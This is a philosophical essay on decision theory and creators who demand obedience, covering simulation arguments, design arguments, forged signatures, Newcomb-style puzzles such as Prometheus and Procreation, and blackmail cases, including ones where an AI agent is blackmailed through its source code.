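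Everett applies Hume's suggestions to simulated worlds. Bostrom left open whether we live in one, but Everett concludes that we very probably do, and that its makers may be no better or wiser than we are. They would still be all-powerful to us, since they could do what they liked with our world. But he also expects that automatic processes will produce the vast majority of such worlds, because a computer can make worlds much faster than a person can design them. If such a process made you, a person might have started it without knowing that you exist. Everett thinks that our world is more orderly than a randomly generated one would be, and that this is some evidence of a more attentive maker.

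### Paley and Darwin

The English clergyman William Paley thought there was very strong evidence of a maker. In *Natural Theology* (1802), he imagines finding a watch on a heath. Its parts fit together to tell the time, and would not do so if their shapes or positions were much different, so he concludes that someone must have designed it, though he might have supposed that a stone had always been there. Paley argues that the parts of living things fit together even better. The eye, for example, has a lens like a telescope's that focuses light on a sensitive surface. He answers the objection that animals come from other animals by saying that we would admire the watch's designer even more if the watch could build new watches.

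Charles Darwin admired Paley's arguments as a student, but later gave them up. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he explained how animals' parts could come to suit their purposes without a designer. Animals vary, and they pass on many of their variations. More are born than can survive, and those with useful variations tend to leave more offspring. An animal with a patch of skin that can tell light from dark does slightly better than one without it. If the patch lies in a shallow pit, the animal can also tell roughly where the light is coming from. Over a great many generations, small improvements can add up to an eye.

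Darwin's explanation greatly weakens Paley's evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that, before thinking about eyes, you give a designer a probability of 0.01, and that the chance of finding something like the eye if there is a designer is 0.9. In 1802 you might have put the chance of finding it without a designer at one in a million. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the probability of a designer is then 0.009/(0.009 + 0.00000099), or about 99.99 percent. Darwin gives you reason to think that eyes are quite likely to arise without a designer. If you put that chance at 0.5, the probability of a designer drops to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.495), or a little under 2 percent.

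Darwin's explanation puts you back about where you were before you considered the eye, but it doesn't show that there is no designer. Someone who had another reason to believe in God could still believe for that reason and add that God works through natural selection.

Other evidence might lower your estimate. In human eyes, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and create a blind spot where they leave through the back of the eye. Natural selection can easily produce a clumsy arrangement like this because it has to build on what is already there, but a perfect designer would have no obvious reason to choose it. The arrangement is much weaker evidence against the sort of maker Hume had in mind, who might well have made mistakes.

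Paley's evidence is also limited when it comes to threats, because the eye would be no less likely if a different god had designed it. Paley argued that there is one God because nature follows a uniform plan, but admitted that this shows only a unity of counsel, which several gods could also have if they agreed.

Evidence that you were designed can give you reason to obey one claimed creator over another even if it fits both equally well, as long as one was more probable to begin with. Suppose that A starts with a probability of 0.02 and B with 0.01, that each would certainly punish you for siding with the other, and that neither could do so unless it had made you. The gap is 0.01, which is too small to justify obeying either. Then you find something that is certain to exist if either of them made you and has a 1 percent chance of existing if neither did. A's probability rises to about 0.50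 and B's to about 0.25. A is still only twice as likely as B, but the gap is now about 0.25, which is large enough to justify obeying A. If someone later shows that a natural process would have produced the same thing anyway, the gap falls back to 0.01 and you can stop obeying A.

### Forged signatures

A creator might try to avoid these problems by signing its work. Suppose A's name is spelled out, in a simple code, in a stretch of your DNA that does nothing else. Natural selection would not produce such a signature. But someone could have forged it, so its strength as evidence that A created you depends on how likely forgery is.

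Suppose that A made 1 percent of 100,000 people like you, or 1,000, and signed 90 percent of those, or 900. If one in a thousand of the 99,000 people A didn't make carries a forged signature, there are 99 forgeries. The probability that A made you, given that you have a signature, is then 900 out of 999, or about 0.90. If one in ten carries a forgery, there are 9,900 forgeries, and the probability drops to 900 out of 10,800, or about 0.08.

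Suppose for now that A can harm you only if it made you, and that it will certainly do so if you refuse. If the harm from complying (d) is 10 and the harm A would do (h) is 100, you should comply when the probability that A made you is above 0.1. The expected harm from refusing is about 90 in the first case, so you should comply, and about 8 in the second, so you should refuse. The signature is the same in both cases, but the forgery rate is different. You should comply if that rate is below about 8 percent and refuse if it is above.

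The starting probability matters as well. If you began by thinking there was one chance in 10,000 that A had made you, a forgery rate of one in a thousand would leave the probability at about 0.08, and you should refuse. A signature that a forger could fake only once in a thousand tries isn't reliable enough to support a claim that unlikely.

Suppose next that you find two signatures, A's and B's, and that at most one is genuine. Each being has a prior probability of 0.01 of having made you and would sign its own work with a probability of 0.9. Forgers produce each false signature independently, at a rate of one in a thousand. A and B then each have a probability of about 0.47 of having made you, and there is about a 5 percent chance that neither did. B's signature has cut the probability for A roughly in half. If B had no objection to your obeying A, A would still be well above the threshold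 of 0.1. If B would punish you for obeying A, the threshold applies to the difference between their probabilities, which is zero, so you should refuse.

Not finding a creator's signature is also evidence. Everett remarks that a creator who wanted us to know about his existence and intentions could have planted better evidence. This point applies especially well to threats, because a threat can't influence anyone who doesn't know about it. Suppose the probability that A made you is 1 percent, and the probability that A would sign its work is 90 percent. If you look carefully and find no signature, the probability that A made you falls to about 0.1 percent.

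### What would be hard to forge

A claimant might try to prove its claim by showing that it knows things only your maker would know. The being in the opening example knew about the defect in your left kidney, but this is weak evidence, because anyone with a scanner could have found it. A description of your kidney that a notary had kept sealed since before you were conceived would be better evidence, because an impostor who came across you later could not have written it. But a spy who had read the designer's plans could have, or someone very good at predicting how your parents' genes would combine.

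The being might instead show that it controls you, as it did when it changed the colour of your eyes. That is hard to fake, since anything that can really change your eyes at will has a good deal of power over you. However, it shows only that the being has power now, not that it made you, just as a surgeon can change the way your heart beats without having made your heart.

Control also makes every other kind of evidence easier to forge. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) replies to a newspaper article which warned that experiments might reveal that we live in a simulation, and that whoever runs it might then switch it off. It argues that a simulator who cared about the results could fake them, for instance by making the instruments report the wrong data. A simulator who can do that could also take credit for a world that someone else made. The thief who stole the builder's computer could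 write his name in your DNA, put a sealed letter in the notary's safe, and give the notary a false memory of receiving it. If someone has that much control over your world, nothing you find inside it can show that he made it.

If you only want to avoid being hurt, this may not matter much. Once the thief has changed the colour of your eyes, you have good reason to think that he can hurt you, even if his signature turns out to be a forgery. So rebutting the evidence of creation weakens a threat only when you had inferred the speaker's power from that evidence. If the speaker has demonstrated its power directly, proving that it didn't make you doesn't remove your reason to comply. Similarly, if A has shown that it controls you and its rival B can only prove that it made you, B's proof is no reason to fear B, and pB may be close to zero.

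A forgery matters more if the argument from ownership works, because a thief who forged the builder's signature would not acquire her authority.

### Rewarding impostors

The calculation about signatures used a fixed forgery rate, but the rate depends on how people respond to signatures. Suppose everyone who finds one pays the year's income, which is worth 10 to whoever receives it. Then anyone who can forge a signature for less than 10 profits each time. Forgers will keep producing them, and the rate will climb from one in a thousand towards the 8 percent at which people should stop paying. If people ignored signatures, nobody would gain by forging them.

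Banks tell customers never to move money because of a phone call, even though the bank may sometimes have a good reason to call. Similarly, if your creator needed to give you a genuine warning that it was about to reuse the memory you run on, you might throw its message away with those from everyone else claiming to be your creator.

You could pay only claimants who pass a test that your maker would find easy and an impostor would find hard, such as producing the sealed description of your kidney. This would exclude forgers with few resources, but not someone who controlled your whole world. You would also refuse a real maker who had not left a description with a notary, and be punished for it. Even so, refusing can lead to smaller losses than paying. When one person in ten carries a forgery, 10,800 of the 100,000 people have signatures. They lose 108,000 in total if they all pay, but 90,000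 if they all refuse, because A punishes only the 900 it really made.

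## Prometheus, who creates only those he expects to comply

The claimants so far have all threatened to hurt you if you refused. A creator could also get obedience without threats, by making only people he expects to obey. HonoreDB, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, described a creator like this in *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011).

A trustworthy being called Omega shows you two boxes, A and B, with $100 in each. You may take both or only box B. Omega then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos, and for each one he guessed whether the person would take only box B when Omega made this offer. If he thought so, he created the embryo and implanted it in a woman; otherwise, he filed the blueprint away. His guesses were very good, though not perfect.

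Omega promises that your choice will have no consequences beyond the money. Prometheus hasn't demanded anything and won't punish you for taking both boxes, so he isn't making a threat. By the simple rule you should take both, because leaving box A costs you $100 and the probability that anyone will harm you for taking it is zero. The only pressure to leave it comes from the thought that Prometheus probably wouldn't have made you if you were someone who would take both boxes.

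### What the decision theories advise

A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because Prometheus decided whether to create her before she was born and nothing she does now can affect that decision. A follower of EDT also takes both. Learning that she was going to take one box would be good news if she were unsure whether she existed, but she already knows she does. Taking both boxes is therefore evidence only that Prometheus guessed wrong about her, and it gets her $200 instead of $100.

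FDT may give the opposite advice. Suppose that Prometheus predicts choices with 99 percent accuracy by working out how each person would reason, and that you value your life, apart from the boxes, at $1,000,000 and never existing at zero. If you are disposed to take one box, you have a 99 percent chance of existing and collecting $100, so your expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,100, or $990,099. If you are disposed to take both, it is 0.01 × $1,000,200, or $10,002. A follower of the updateless version of FDT therefore takes only box B, just as she does when box B is transparent and she can see a million dollars in it.

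That calculation includes the cases in which you never exist. If you leave them out, on the grounds that nobody is there to be better or worse off, people who take one box get $100 and people who take both get $200.

The same issue affects the usual argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which is that people who do so end up richer. Suppose Prometheus had 1,000 blueprints, 500 for people who would take one box and 500 for people who would take both. He would create about 495 of the first group, who would leave with $100 each, and about 5 of the second, who would leave with $200 each. In a comment on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, ArisKatsaris pointed out that all of these people exist and that those who take both boxes do better. Taking one box wins only if you count the 495 unused two-box blueprints as people who lost.

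If you had thought you were equally likely to take one box or two, Omega's news should make you 99 percent confident that you will take one. But this forecast doesn't give you a reason to take one. Similarly, a woman who learns that 99 percent of people from her village vote for the same party has not learned a reason to vote for it.

FDT's advice also depends on how Prometheus makes his predictions. If he only checks for a gene that tends to go with taking one box, without considering how you would reason, then the gene is like the lesion in the smoking problem, and a follower of FDT takes both boxes. At the other extreme, he might run a conscious simulation of you and watch what it does. Some commenters said the puzzle only made sense to them this way. You might be the simulation, in which case taking both boxes could lead Prometheus to switch you off and never create the person you are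 a model of. Even a follower of CDT might then take one box, but she would do it to prevent outcomes that could still happen.

### Evolution as a creator

HonoreDB meant the story as a trap for people who take one box. Our actual creator is evolution by natural selection, which HonoreDB calls Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

We often explain a thing by what it will be good for, as when we say that a knife has a handle because the handle will stop you cutting yourself. A later event can't cause an earlier one, so strictly the explanation is that the knife's designer expected this. Similarly, someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may say that box B contains a million dollars because she isn't going to take box A. By the same reasoning, HonoreDB argues, you exist because you are going to have lots of children. If you take one box, you should therefore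 try to have as many descendants as possible, even if that means cheating, raping or murdering. HonoreDB suggests weighing a lower chance of having existed against everything else you care about. On this view you should make some sacrifices, but you shouldn't worship Azathoth unless you think never having existed is infinitely bad. HonoreDB found this conclusion repugnant and asked readers to refute it.

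The most common reply was that Prometheus rejected people because of what he thought they would do, whereas evolution doesn't predict anyone's behavior. Natural selection makes genes more common only after their carriers have reproduced, so your choices can't affect the process until you have made them. People who have no interest in leaving descendants still exist.

HonoreDB answered that a predictor doesn't need to think. Suppose Omega looks for the past player of Newcomb's game who most resembles you, and puts the million in box B if and only if that player took one box. If you have a 95 percent chance of choosing as that player did, taking one box averages $950,000 and taking both averages $51,000, the same as with a thinking predictor who is right 95 percent of the time. This is a good answer if you follow EDT. A follower of FDT would also want to know whether you resemble the past player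 because you both reason the same way.

Another commenter applied this to evolution by treating your parents as the past players. You already know how they chose, because they had you. So box B is full, and if you are one of the 5 percent who differ from their parents, you can safely take the extra $1,000. Other commenters pointed out that, by the same reasoning, you should take both boxes whenever you can see the million. Anyone who would take only box B in that case needs a different answer to Azathoth.

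She has one, because her parents weren't predicting her or working through her problem. They had probably never heard of an argument that they should have children in order to have existed, so her response to it doesn't come from a procedure that they also ran. One commenter imagined a planet where the argument might work. Conditions there stay almost the same for an immense number of generations, and no generation can leave messages for the next, so people today face the same choice their ancestors faced and may well think about it the same way. Earth is different, since humans have had decision theory for less than a century.

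### The comparison with the smoking lesion

A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* argued that Azathoth's problem is a version of the smoking lesion problem. Behaving well in defiance of your instincts corresponds to smoking, and genes that incline you to behave well correspond to the lesion. People with such genes may have been less likely to be born, but you can't improve your chances of having been born by giving in to your instincts now. If this is right, any theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem, as FDT does, lets you ignore Azathoth.

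One objection was that the smoking lesion is linked only to an urge, so once you notice that you want to smoke, smoking gives you no further evidence about your health. Natural selection is linked to whether people actually have children, which makes it seem more like Newcomb's predictor, who responds to your final decision. The reply was that your decision determines whether your genes are passed on after you, but not whether they were passed on before you.

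HonoreDB's defenders then considered the matter at the level of genes. If your ancestors had carried a gene that made people decide against having children, you would not exist. But this is true only if the gene always has that effect. If you carry a gene that merely inclines people against having children, you know that your ancestors had children despite carrying it. Evolution therefore gives you much less reason to comply than Prometheus does, even if FDT is right about him.

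### Self-mutilation or a million dollars

Leaving $100 behind costs little, and someone might do it just to be safe. ArisKatsaris proposed a harder version. You can choose between horrible self-mutilation and a million dollars, and Prometheus created only people he believed would choose the mutilation. If he is right 99.99 percent of the time, about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one who takes the money. ArisKatsaris said he would take the money, because he already knew that he was himself and he was the one he was concerned about.

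If never existing counts as zero, the updateless calculation favours mutilation. Suppose your life is worth $10 million to you and mutilation would reduce that to $1 million. If you are disposed to mutilate yourself, you have a 0.9999 chance of existing with a life worth $1 million, for an expected value of $999,900. If you are disposed to take the money, you have a 0.0001 chance of existing with a life worth $11 million, for an expected value of $1,100. On this calculation, you should mutilate yourself even if your life afterwards would be only slightly better than never existing.

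In general, let v be the value of your life, d how much of that value you lose by doing what your creator wanted, and a the probability that he predicts you correctly. Complying has an expected value of a × (v − d), and refusing has an expected value of (1 − a) × v, ignoring any reward for refusing. So you should comply whenever d is less than v × (2a − 1)/a. At an accuracy of 99 percent, a creator could get you to give up almost 99 percent of what makes your life worth living without taking any action against you.

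ArisKatsaris also replaced Prometheus with ordinary parents. Suppose your mother had you because she was 99.9 percent certain you would support the Boston Celtics. You surely don't have to support them if you hate basketball. Nor do you have to become a jihadist because your parents expected it, especially if they have since given up their religion. HonoreDB agreed that these were better examples than Azathoth, because real parents sometimes can predict how a child will turn out, and added that the argument, if it worked, would be a marvellous way to make an AI want to do what its creators intended.

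One commenter thought people should collectively refuse such parents, to discourage others from trying the same thing. This might work on parents who want a child anyway. It is less promising against Prometheus, because he does not create you if he expects you to refuse, whereas a stranger who expects refusal may just leave you alone.

### Bob the Jerk

In Creating Bob the Jerk, a puzzle from 2012, the favour you owe is to create someone else, rather than to leave money behind as Prometheus wanted. Omega gives you a machine that can make Bob, an unpleasant man whose existence would make your life worse, and you must decide whether to switch it on. If Bob had existed and you hadn't, he would have created you if and only if he thought you would create him.

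A commenter simplified the puzzle by removing Bob. In this version, Prometheus tells you that he tossed a coin and created you because it came up heads. If it had come up tails, he would have created you only if he thought you would give him $100 after heads. He now asks for the $100. The case closely resembles *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which Omega asks you for $100 after a coin toss and might have given you $10,000 for being willing to pay if the coin had landed the other way. Prometheus offers existence instead of the $10,000.

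Followers of CDT and EDT keep their money because the coin has already landed. An agent with an updateless policy compares a half chance of losing $100 with a half chance of gaining a life, and pays if its life is worth more than $100. But you have less reason to pay this Prometheus than the original one. He creates everyone whose coin comes up heads, including people who will refuse to pay him, so your existence is no evidence that you will pay.

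Tossing a coin also makes the bargain look fairer than it was with Bob. One commenter supposed that worlds where you come first and worlds where Bob comes first are equally common. If you wouldn't create him, you exist in half of them, so a life worth v has an average value of v/2. If you would, you exist in all of them but have to put up with Bob, which lowers that value by x. Creating him is better only if v − x is greater than v/2, which means he must take away less than half the value of your life.

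Others doubted that Bob was as likely to exist as you. Bob is defined as someone who would create you specifically, so a full description of him must include a description of you, and more complicated people are presumably less likely to exist. If Bob comes first in only one world in a thousand, the expected value of refusing is 0.999 × v, and you should create him only if doing so would reduce the value of your life by less than a thousandth. There could also be an Anti-Bob, who would create you only if you did not create Bob. He is the counterpart of the god who favours sceptics, and you would need some reason to think him less likely than Bob before doing anything for either of them.

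### Coin Flip Creation

In both of these puzzles, there are some people the creator doesn't make. *Did EDT get it right all along* (Treutlein, 2017) describes a creator who makes you whatever happens, but decides at random how you will behave. Omega offers you the two boxes from Newcomb's problem, a transparent one with $1,000 and an opaque one. It explains that it created you and tossed a coin on the day you were born. If the coin landed heads, Omega designed you to take only the opaque box when you faced this problem, and put $1,000,000 inside. If it landed tails, Omega designed you to take both boxes, and left the opaque one empty.

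Under EDT, you should take only the opaque box, because you would then be certain to find the million, whereas CDT implies taking both, because you can't affect the coin. Treutlein thinks that FDT and similar theories also imply taking both, since a coin is not a prediction of anyone's decision. He concludes that EDT is right and these theories are wrong. He also thinks people should therefore reconsider the smoking lesion, because the coin, like the lesion, causes both the choice and the outcome.

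A commenter defended the other theories with a story about three gurus, who teach CDT, EDT, and a theory like FDT. Omega makes six children, three after a coin lands heads and three after it lands tails, and gives each guru one child from each group. When the children grow up, one of each guru's pupils takes only the opaque box and gets the million, while the other takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The EDT pupil whose coin came up tails intends to take one box but inexplicably takes both. The three gurus' pupils do equally well, so EDT deserves no credit for the million.

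Treutlein replied that Omega could have made the children unable to believe the wrong guru, so that none of them would do something they hadn't meant to do. That is possible, but the coin would then also determine which theory each child believes, and it is still hard to see why EDT should get the credit. Another commenter, who defended FDT, similarly blamed the coin if you take both boxes and get only $1,000.

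Defenders of these theories don't all agree that you should take both boxes. One argued that an agent who takes one box can't be in the world where the coin came up tails, because Omega would have put a different agent there. By deciding to take one box, you in effect choose which world you live in. Treutlein welcomed this argument, but pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that you shouldn't smoke in the lesion problem, and that the theory might then be an updateless version of EDT.

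Treutlein's second version of the problem is harder for FDT. Omega tosses the coin and creates you as before, but then simulates your decision and fills the opaque box only if the simulation takes one box. If you follow FDT, you now have a reason to take one box, because Omega's simulation runs your decision procedure. But the simulation will always make the choice the coin determined, so the box contains the million in exactly the same cases as before. It seems strange that your decision should depend on whether Omega runs the simulation.

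Many people feel that you have no choice in either version. Treutlein answers that physics determines all our choices, yet we still have to make them. But an ordinary person whose choices are determined can still respond to reasons. If you tell her that the bridge is down, she takes another road. Omega, by contrast, has fixed how many boxes you will take, whatever anyone tells you. If a creator has fixed your behaviour that firmly, you may be able to predict what you will do from evidence of what it did, but there is little point in asking what you should do.

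### Schwarz's Procreation

One of Wolfgang Schwarz's objections to FDT, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, concerns a creator who had no particular interest in being obeyed. Suppose you are deciding whether to have children. You know they would make you miserable, but you would much rather exist miserably than not exist. You also have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not have had you. So FDT advises you to have them, and you are miserable. Someone in your position who followed CDT would stay childless and be happy.

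In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000, and supposes that your father's choice matches yours 99 percent of the time. For a follower of FDT, having children averages 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and not having them averages 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A follower of CDT takes her father's choice as settled, so she compares $100,000 with $1,000,000. Heighn accepts that she ends up better off than the FDT follower, but says she had an easier problem because her father didn't share her decision theory.

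In an earlier post, *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's “On Functional Decision Theory”*, Heighn gives both daughters a father who follows CDT. The daughter who follows FDT sees that her father's choice doesn't depend on hers, so she stays childless and is happy. The daughter who follows CDT would also stay childless, but her father reasoned as she does, so she almost certainly never exists. Heighn therefore proposes a fairer case, Procreation*, in which the father used whatever decision procedure his child uses. Followers of FDT then exist but are miserable, while followers of CDT mostly never exist, which Heighn counts as a win for FDT.

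A reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected that anyone facing the choice already exists, so FDT wins only if you care about how many possible worlds contain you as well as how well your life goes in this one. Heighn answered that if your father's choice always matches yours, your existence implies that you will have children, and there isn't much left to decide. That answer is fair when the match is perfect, but if it is only very good, a few people who follow CDT do exist and are happy without children.

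Other defenders of FDT say Schwarz's case is impossible. If your father also hated the thought of having children, he must have had them only to secure his own existence, and the same goes for his father. But some earlier ancestor had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and none of you would exist. If your father had a different reason for having children, he faced a different choice from yours, and FDT doesn't tell you to match it. Schwarz replied that he had only said you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice. You could be wrong about that, and CDT and EDT both handle the case without paradox.

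Suppose q is the probability that your father's choice depended on the same reasoning as yours, and that otherwise he would have had you anyway. With Heighn's figures, FDT recommends having children only if q is above about 0.91. Few people could be that sure of how their fathers reasoned, but Schwarz can still stipulate that you are, and then the objection stands.

The two sides also disagree about how to test a decision theory. Schwarz grants that in some problems selfish followers of FDT do better on average than selfish followers of CDT, but sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better in Procreation. He would rather ask which theory leads to better results in the situations people actually face, however they got there. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that a decision theory should specify what it is rational to do, not what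 kind of agent it would be best to be. On this approach, a childless daughter's choice can't be criticized on the grounds that she was unlikely to exist.

### Whether never existing is a loss

A follower of FDT who obeys Prometheus has to think that never existing would be a loss, and that she should take this loss into account even though she knows she has escaped it. The son or daughter in Schwarz's example values existing very highly, but Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant because nobody can now choose not to have existed. Other people would reject the argument for obeying even if they could make that choice.

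HonoreDB distinguishes ceasing to exist from never having existed, and recognises that some people mind only the first. But HonoreDB thinks the universe is better for having HonoreDB in it, and suspects that most people feel the same about themselves. This preference seems coherent, since you can be glad that your parents met and think a history in which they didn't would be worse.

It doesn't follow that anyone in that history would have been worse off. If Prometheus files away a blueprint, the person it describes never exists to be disappointed. One of HonoreDB's readers remarked that she didn't feel she was thwarting her possible children by not having as many as she could. Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* defends a similar intuition about morality, that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be not worth living, but no moral reason to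 create someone just because her life would be good. If never existing were an ordinary loss, it would be hard to explain why we have no moral reason to spare people from it.

Frick is writing about what we owe to others, and a defender of FDT could say that what you want for yourself is a separate matter. You may care more about your own existence than about a stranger's. But the calculation for Prometheus requires more than a preference, because you have to average the value of your life with a number for never existing, and it isn't obvious how anyone would arrive at that number. Meijers notes that the philosopher David Benatar thinks it is always wrong to bring people into existence. Someone who agreed with him might well rate never existing above her own life. If she rated it more than about $99 higher, the same updateless calculation would favor taking both of Prometheus's boxes.

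Someone who cares about everyone equally needs to know what Prometheus does when he rejects a blueprint. If he uses another one instead, somebody else lives, and she has no reason to mind that it isn't her. If he makes fewer people, her choice depends on how she combines their welfare. As another commenter said, someone who wants the greatest total happiness will want people to take one box, so that Prometheus makes more of them. Someone who wants the highest average will want them to take both, since the people who exist will then be $100 richer.

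A follower of FDT could avoid the worst results by ignoring any situation in which she never exists. One of HonoreDB's readers suggested reading updateless decision theory this way, though he wasn't sure the theory allowed it. Such a follower would take both of Prometheus's boxes, and would take the million dollars instead of mutilating herself. She would still pay the driver who rescues Parfit's traveller from the desert, because someone who wouldn't pay is left there to die. There is a real difference between the cases, because the traveller left in the desert exists and suffers for it, though a defender of the full updateless policy will call the exception arbitrary.

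If that difference matters, you may have less reason to comply with someone who made you than with someone who saved you. Suppose a stranger pulled you out of a river when you were two, only because she predicted that you would give her $100 thirty years later. If you were someone who would refuse, you would probably have drowned, and a child who drowns loses almost everything. A follower of FDT has as much reason to pay the stranger as to do what Prometheus wanted, and more if they doubt that never existing is a loss.

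## A designer who blackmails its own creation

Prometheus got people to leave money behind just by choosing whom to make, without threatening anyone. A designer could go further by choosing what to build and then threatening it. To see what the design adds to the threat, it helps to start with a blackmailer who designed nothing and is only very good at predicting people.

### Mechanical blackmail

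Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has discovered a secret that would cost both you and her $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that sends you a letter and then publishes the secret 24 hours later unless you have wired her $1,000. She can't stop the program once it starts. She wants the $1,000 but won't risk publication for it, so she starts the program only if she predicts that you will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The question is whether you should pay now that the letter has arrived.

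This is a threat and not a warning, because publication would leave her $1,000,000 worse off than if she had never written to you. She would never choose to publish the secret when the time came, so she has set things up to make that choice unnecessary.

A follower of CDT treats the program as fixed, because it is already running and she can't affect it. She will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. A follower of EDT also pays, because once she has the letter, learning that she will pay would be much better news than learning that she will refuse. The blackmailer can predict both decisions, so she sends the letter to both of them.

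A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave one answer or the other to such a letter:

1. If the answer is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it and starts the program, and the follower of FDT loses $1,000.
2. If the answer is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that too and never starts the program, and the follower of FDT loses nothing.

So she refuses, even with the letter in her hand, just as she leaves the $1,000 behind when she can see that both of Newcomb's boxes are full. Followers of CDT and EDT agree that it is better to be known as someone who refuses. Before the blackmailer made her prediction, either would have paid for a way to bind herself to refuse, but neither thinks this is a reason to refuse once the letter has arrived.

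If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a follower of FDT never gets the letter. But suppose the blackmailer has a probability e of mistaking a refuser for a payer. A refuser then loses e × $1,000,000 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09 percent, at which refusers lose $900 on average. (They also say that a follower of FDT would pay at 0.011 percent, but refusers would then lose only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11 percent.) At higher error rates, FDT recommends paying. If the blackmailer mistakes one refuser in a hundred for a payer, for example, refusing costs $10,000 on average.

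### Retro blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar case, in which an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has the agent's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once she releases the virus, only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. An agent that follows CDT pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million.

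Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT has different implications for an engineer who is deciding what kind of agent to build. Under CDT, he should build an agent that refuses, because his choice affects what the researcher will find in the code.

You might expect a clever agent to fix the problem itself. If it follows CDT and knows that someone is about to steal its code, it will rewrite itself to refuse blackmail, because the thief will then find the new code. In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent still has time to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus, and she takes this into account when she predicts what it will do. CDT now tells the agent to leave itself alone:

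1. The researcher will base her prediction on the original code.
2. Nothing the agent does now can change that code or what she works out from it.
3. If she works out that the agent will make itself refuse, she will leave it alone, whether or not it really does so.
4. If she works out that it won't, she will release the virus, and the agent will then be better off paying.
5. So rewriting itself can't help the agent, and might cost it $50 million.

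The researcher follows this reasoning, sees that the agent will pay, and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent certain she would release it might pay $49 million to stop someone from removing its willingness to pay.

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) recognizes that anyone who works through its original code is following the same reasoning it is using now, and will reach the same answer. If the agent decides to refuse to give in to the blackmail, its designer will find that it refuses when she works through the code.

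An agent needs more than an updateless policy to get this result. If it picks the policy whose causal effects would be best, it will refuse a researcher who steals its code afterwards, because its policy affects what she finds, but it will pay one who already has the original code, because its policy has no effect on what she reads there. To refuse her too, it must recognise that her prediction and its own choice come from the same procedure. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to formalise this idea.

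### Whether to refuse once the letter has arrived

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer writes to say he will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. People who refuse may get fewer of these letters, he says, but you have already got one, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might get the letter, and that you are certain never to face anything like this again, so you can't be refusing to protect your reputation.

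In *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's “On Functional Decision Theory”*, Heighn answers that this doesn't matter, because followers of FDT never end up in that situation. That is true only if the blackmailer never makes a mistake, which Schwarz has ruled out. A better answer is that they rarely end up in it. Suppose there are 10,000 people who would refuse mechanical blackmail and 10,000 who would pay, and the blackmailer mistakes 0.09 percent of the refusers for payers. Nine refusers get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, $9 million in total. All the payers get it and lose $1,000 each, $10 million in total.

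The refusers do slightly better as a group, but nine of them are ruined, and each of the nine could have saved $999,000 by paying. Schwarz doesn't think someone who has received a letter should base her decision on the group's average.

The philosopher William MacAskill has a more extreme case. You can see a bomb in one of two boxes. Taking that box will burn you to death, and taking the other costs $100. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she predicted that you would pay the $100. According to FDT, you should take the box with the bomb, since people who would take it almost never find a bomb there. Heighn defends this in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, arguing that it makes sense unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. The arithmetic is right for someone choosing a policy before the predictor has acted.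 But a person who can already see the bomb is certain to burn to death if she takes that box, so the one in a trillion trillion chance no longer applies to her.

Heighn also asks which decision theory you would want to run, knowing you might meet a blackmailer. Procreation raised the same dispute about how to test a decision theory. Schwarz seems right that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept.

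One of his readers suggested instead that the person reading the letter might be a hypothetical version of you that the blackmailer is thinking about. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. This is a good answer unless the blackmailer makes her predictions by running a conscious copy of you, since the copy would be just as sure that it was real.

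Schwarz thinks a better way to build an agent that resists blackmail is to change what it wants. If you were proud or vengeful enough to value the blackmailer's ruin at more than $999,000, you would refuse her even if you followed CDT, and she would know not to write. Heighn objects that this replaces the problem with a different one. The objection is fair if the aim is to find the correct decision theory, but it doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants his agent left alone.

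### When the blackmailer made you

Suppose the blackmailer is also your designer. She has had your original plans since before you existed, so she is always in the position of the researcher in retro blackmail. If you follow CDT and hear that a stranger will start studying you tomorrow, you can protect yourself by making a binding promise tonight. A promise can't protect you from your designer, because you can't make one early enough to affect the plans. So you will give in if the threat is credible and the demand is smaller than the threatened harm.

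FDT may recommend the opposite, because a designer can be unusually good at predicting what she has made. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether their own agent will cooperate with them. Suppose such a programmer blackmails her agent. If she threatens it with the market virus, refusing costs it $15 million on average (10 percent of $150 million) and paying costs $100 million, so FDT recommends refusing. If she uses mechanical blackmail, refusing costs $100,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends paying. But if she studies the code until she mistakes only one refuser in 10,000 for a payer, refusing mechanical blackmail costs $100 on average, and FDT recommends refusing.

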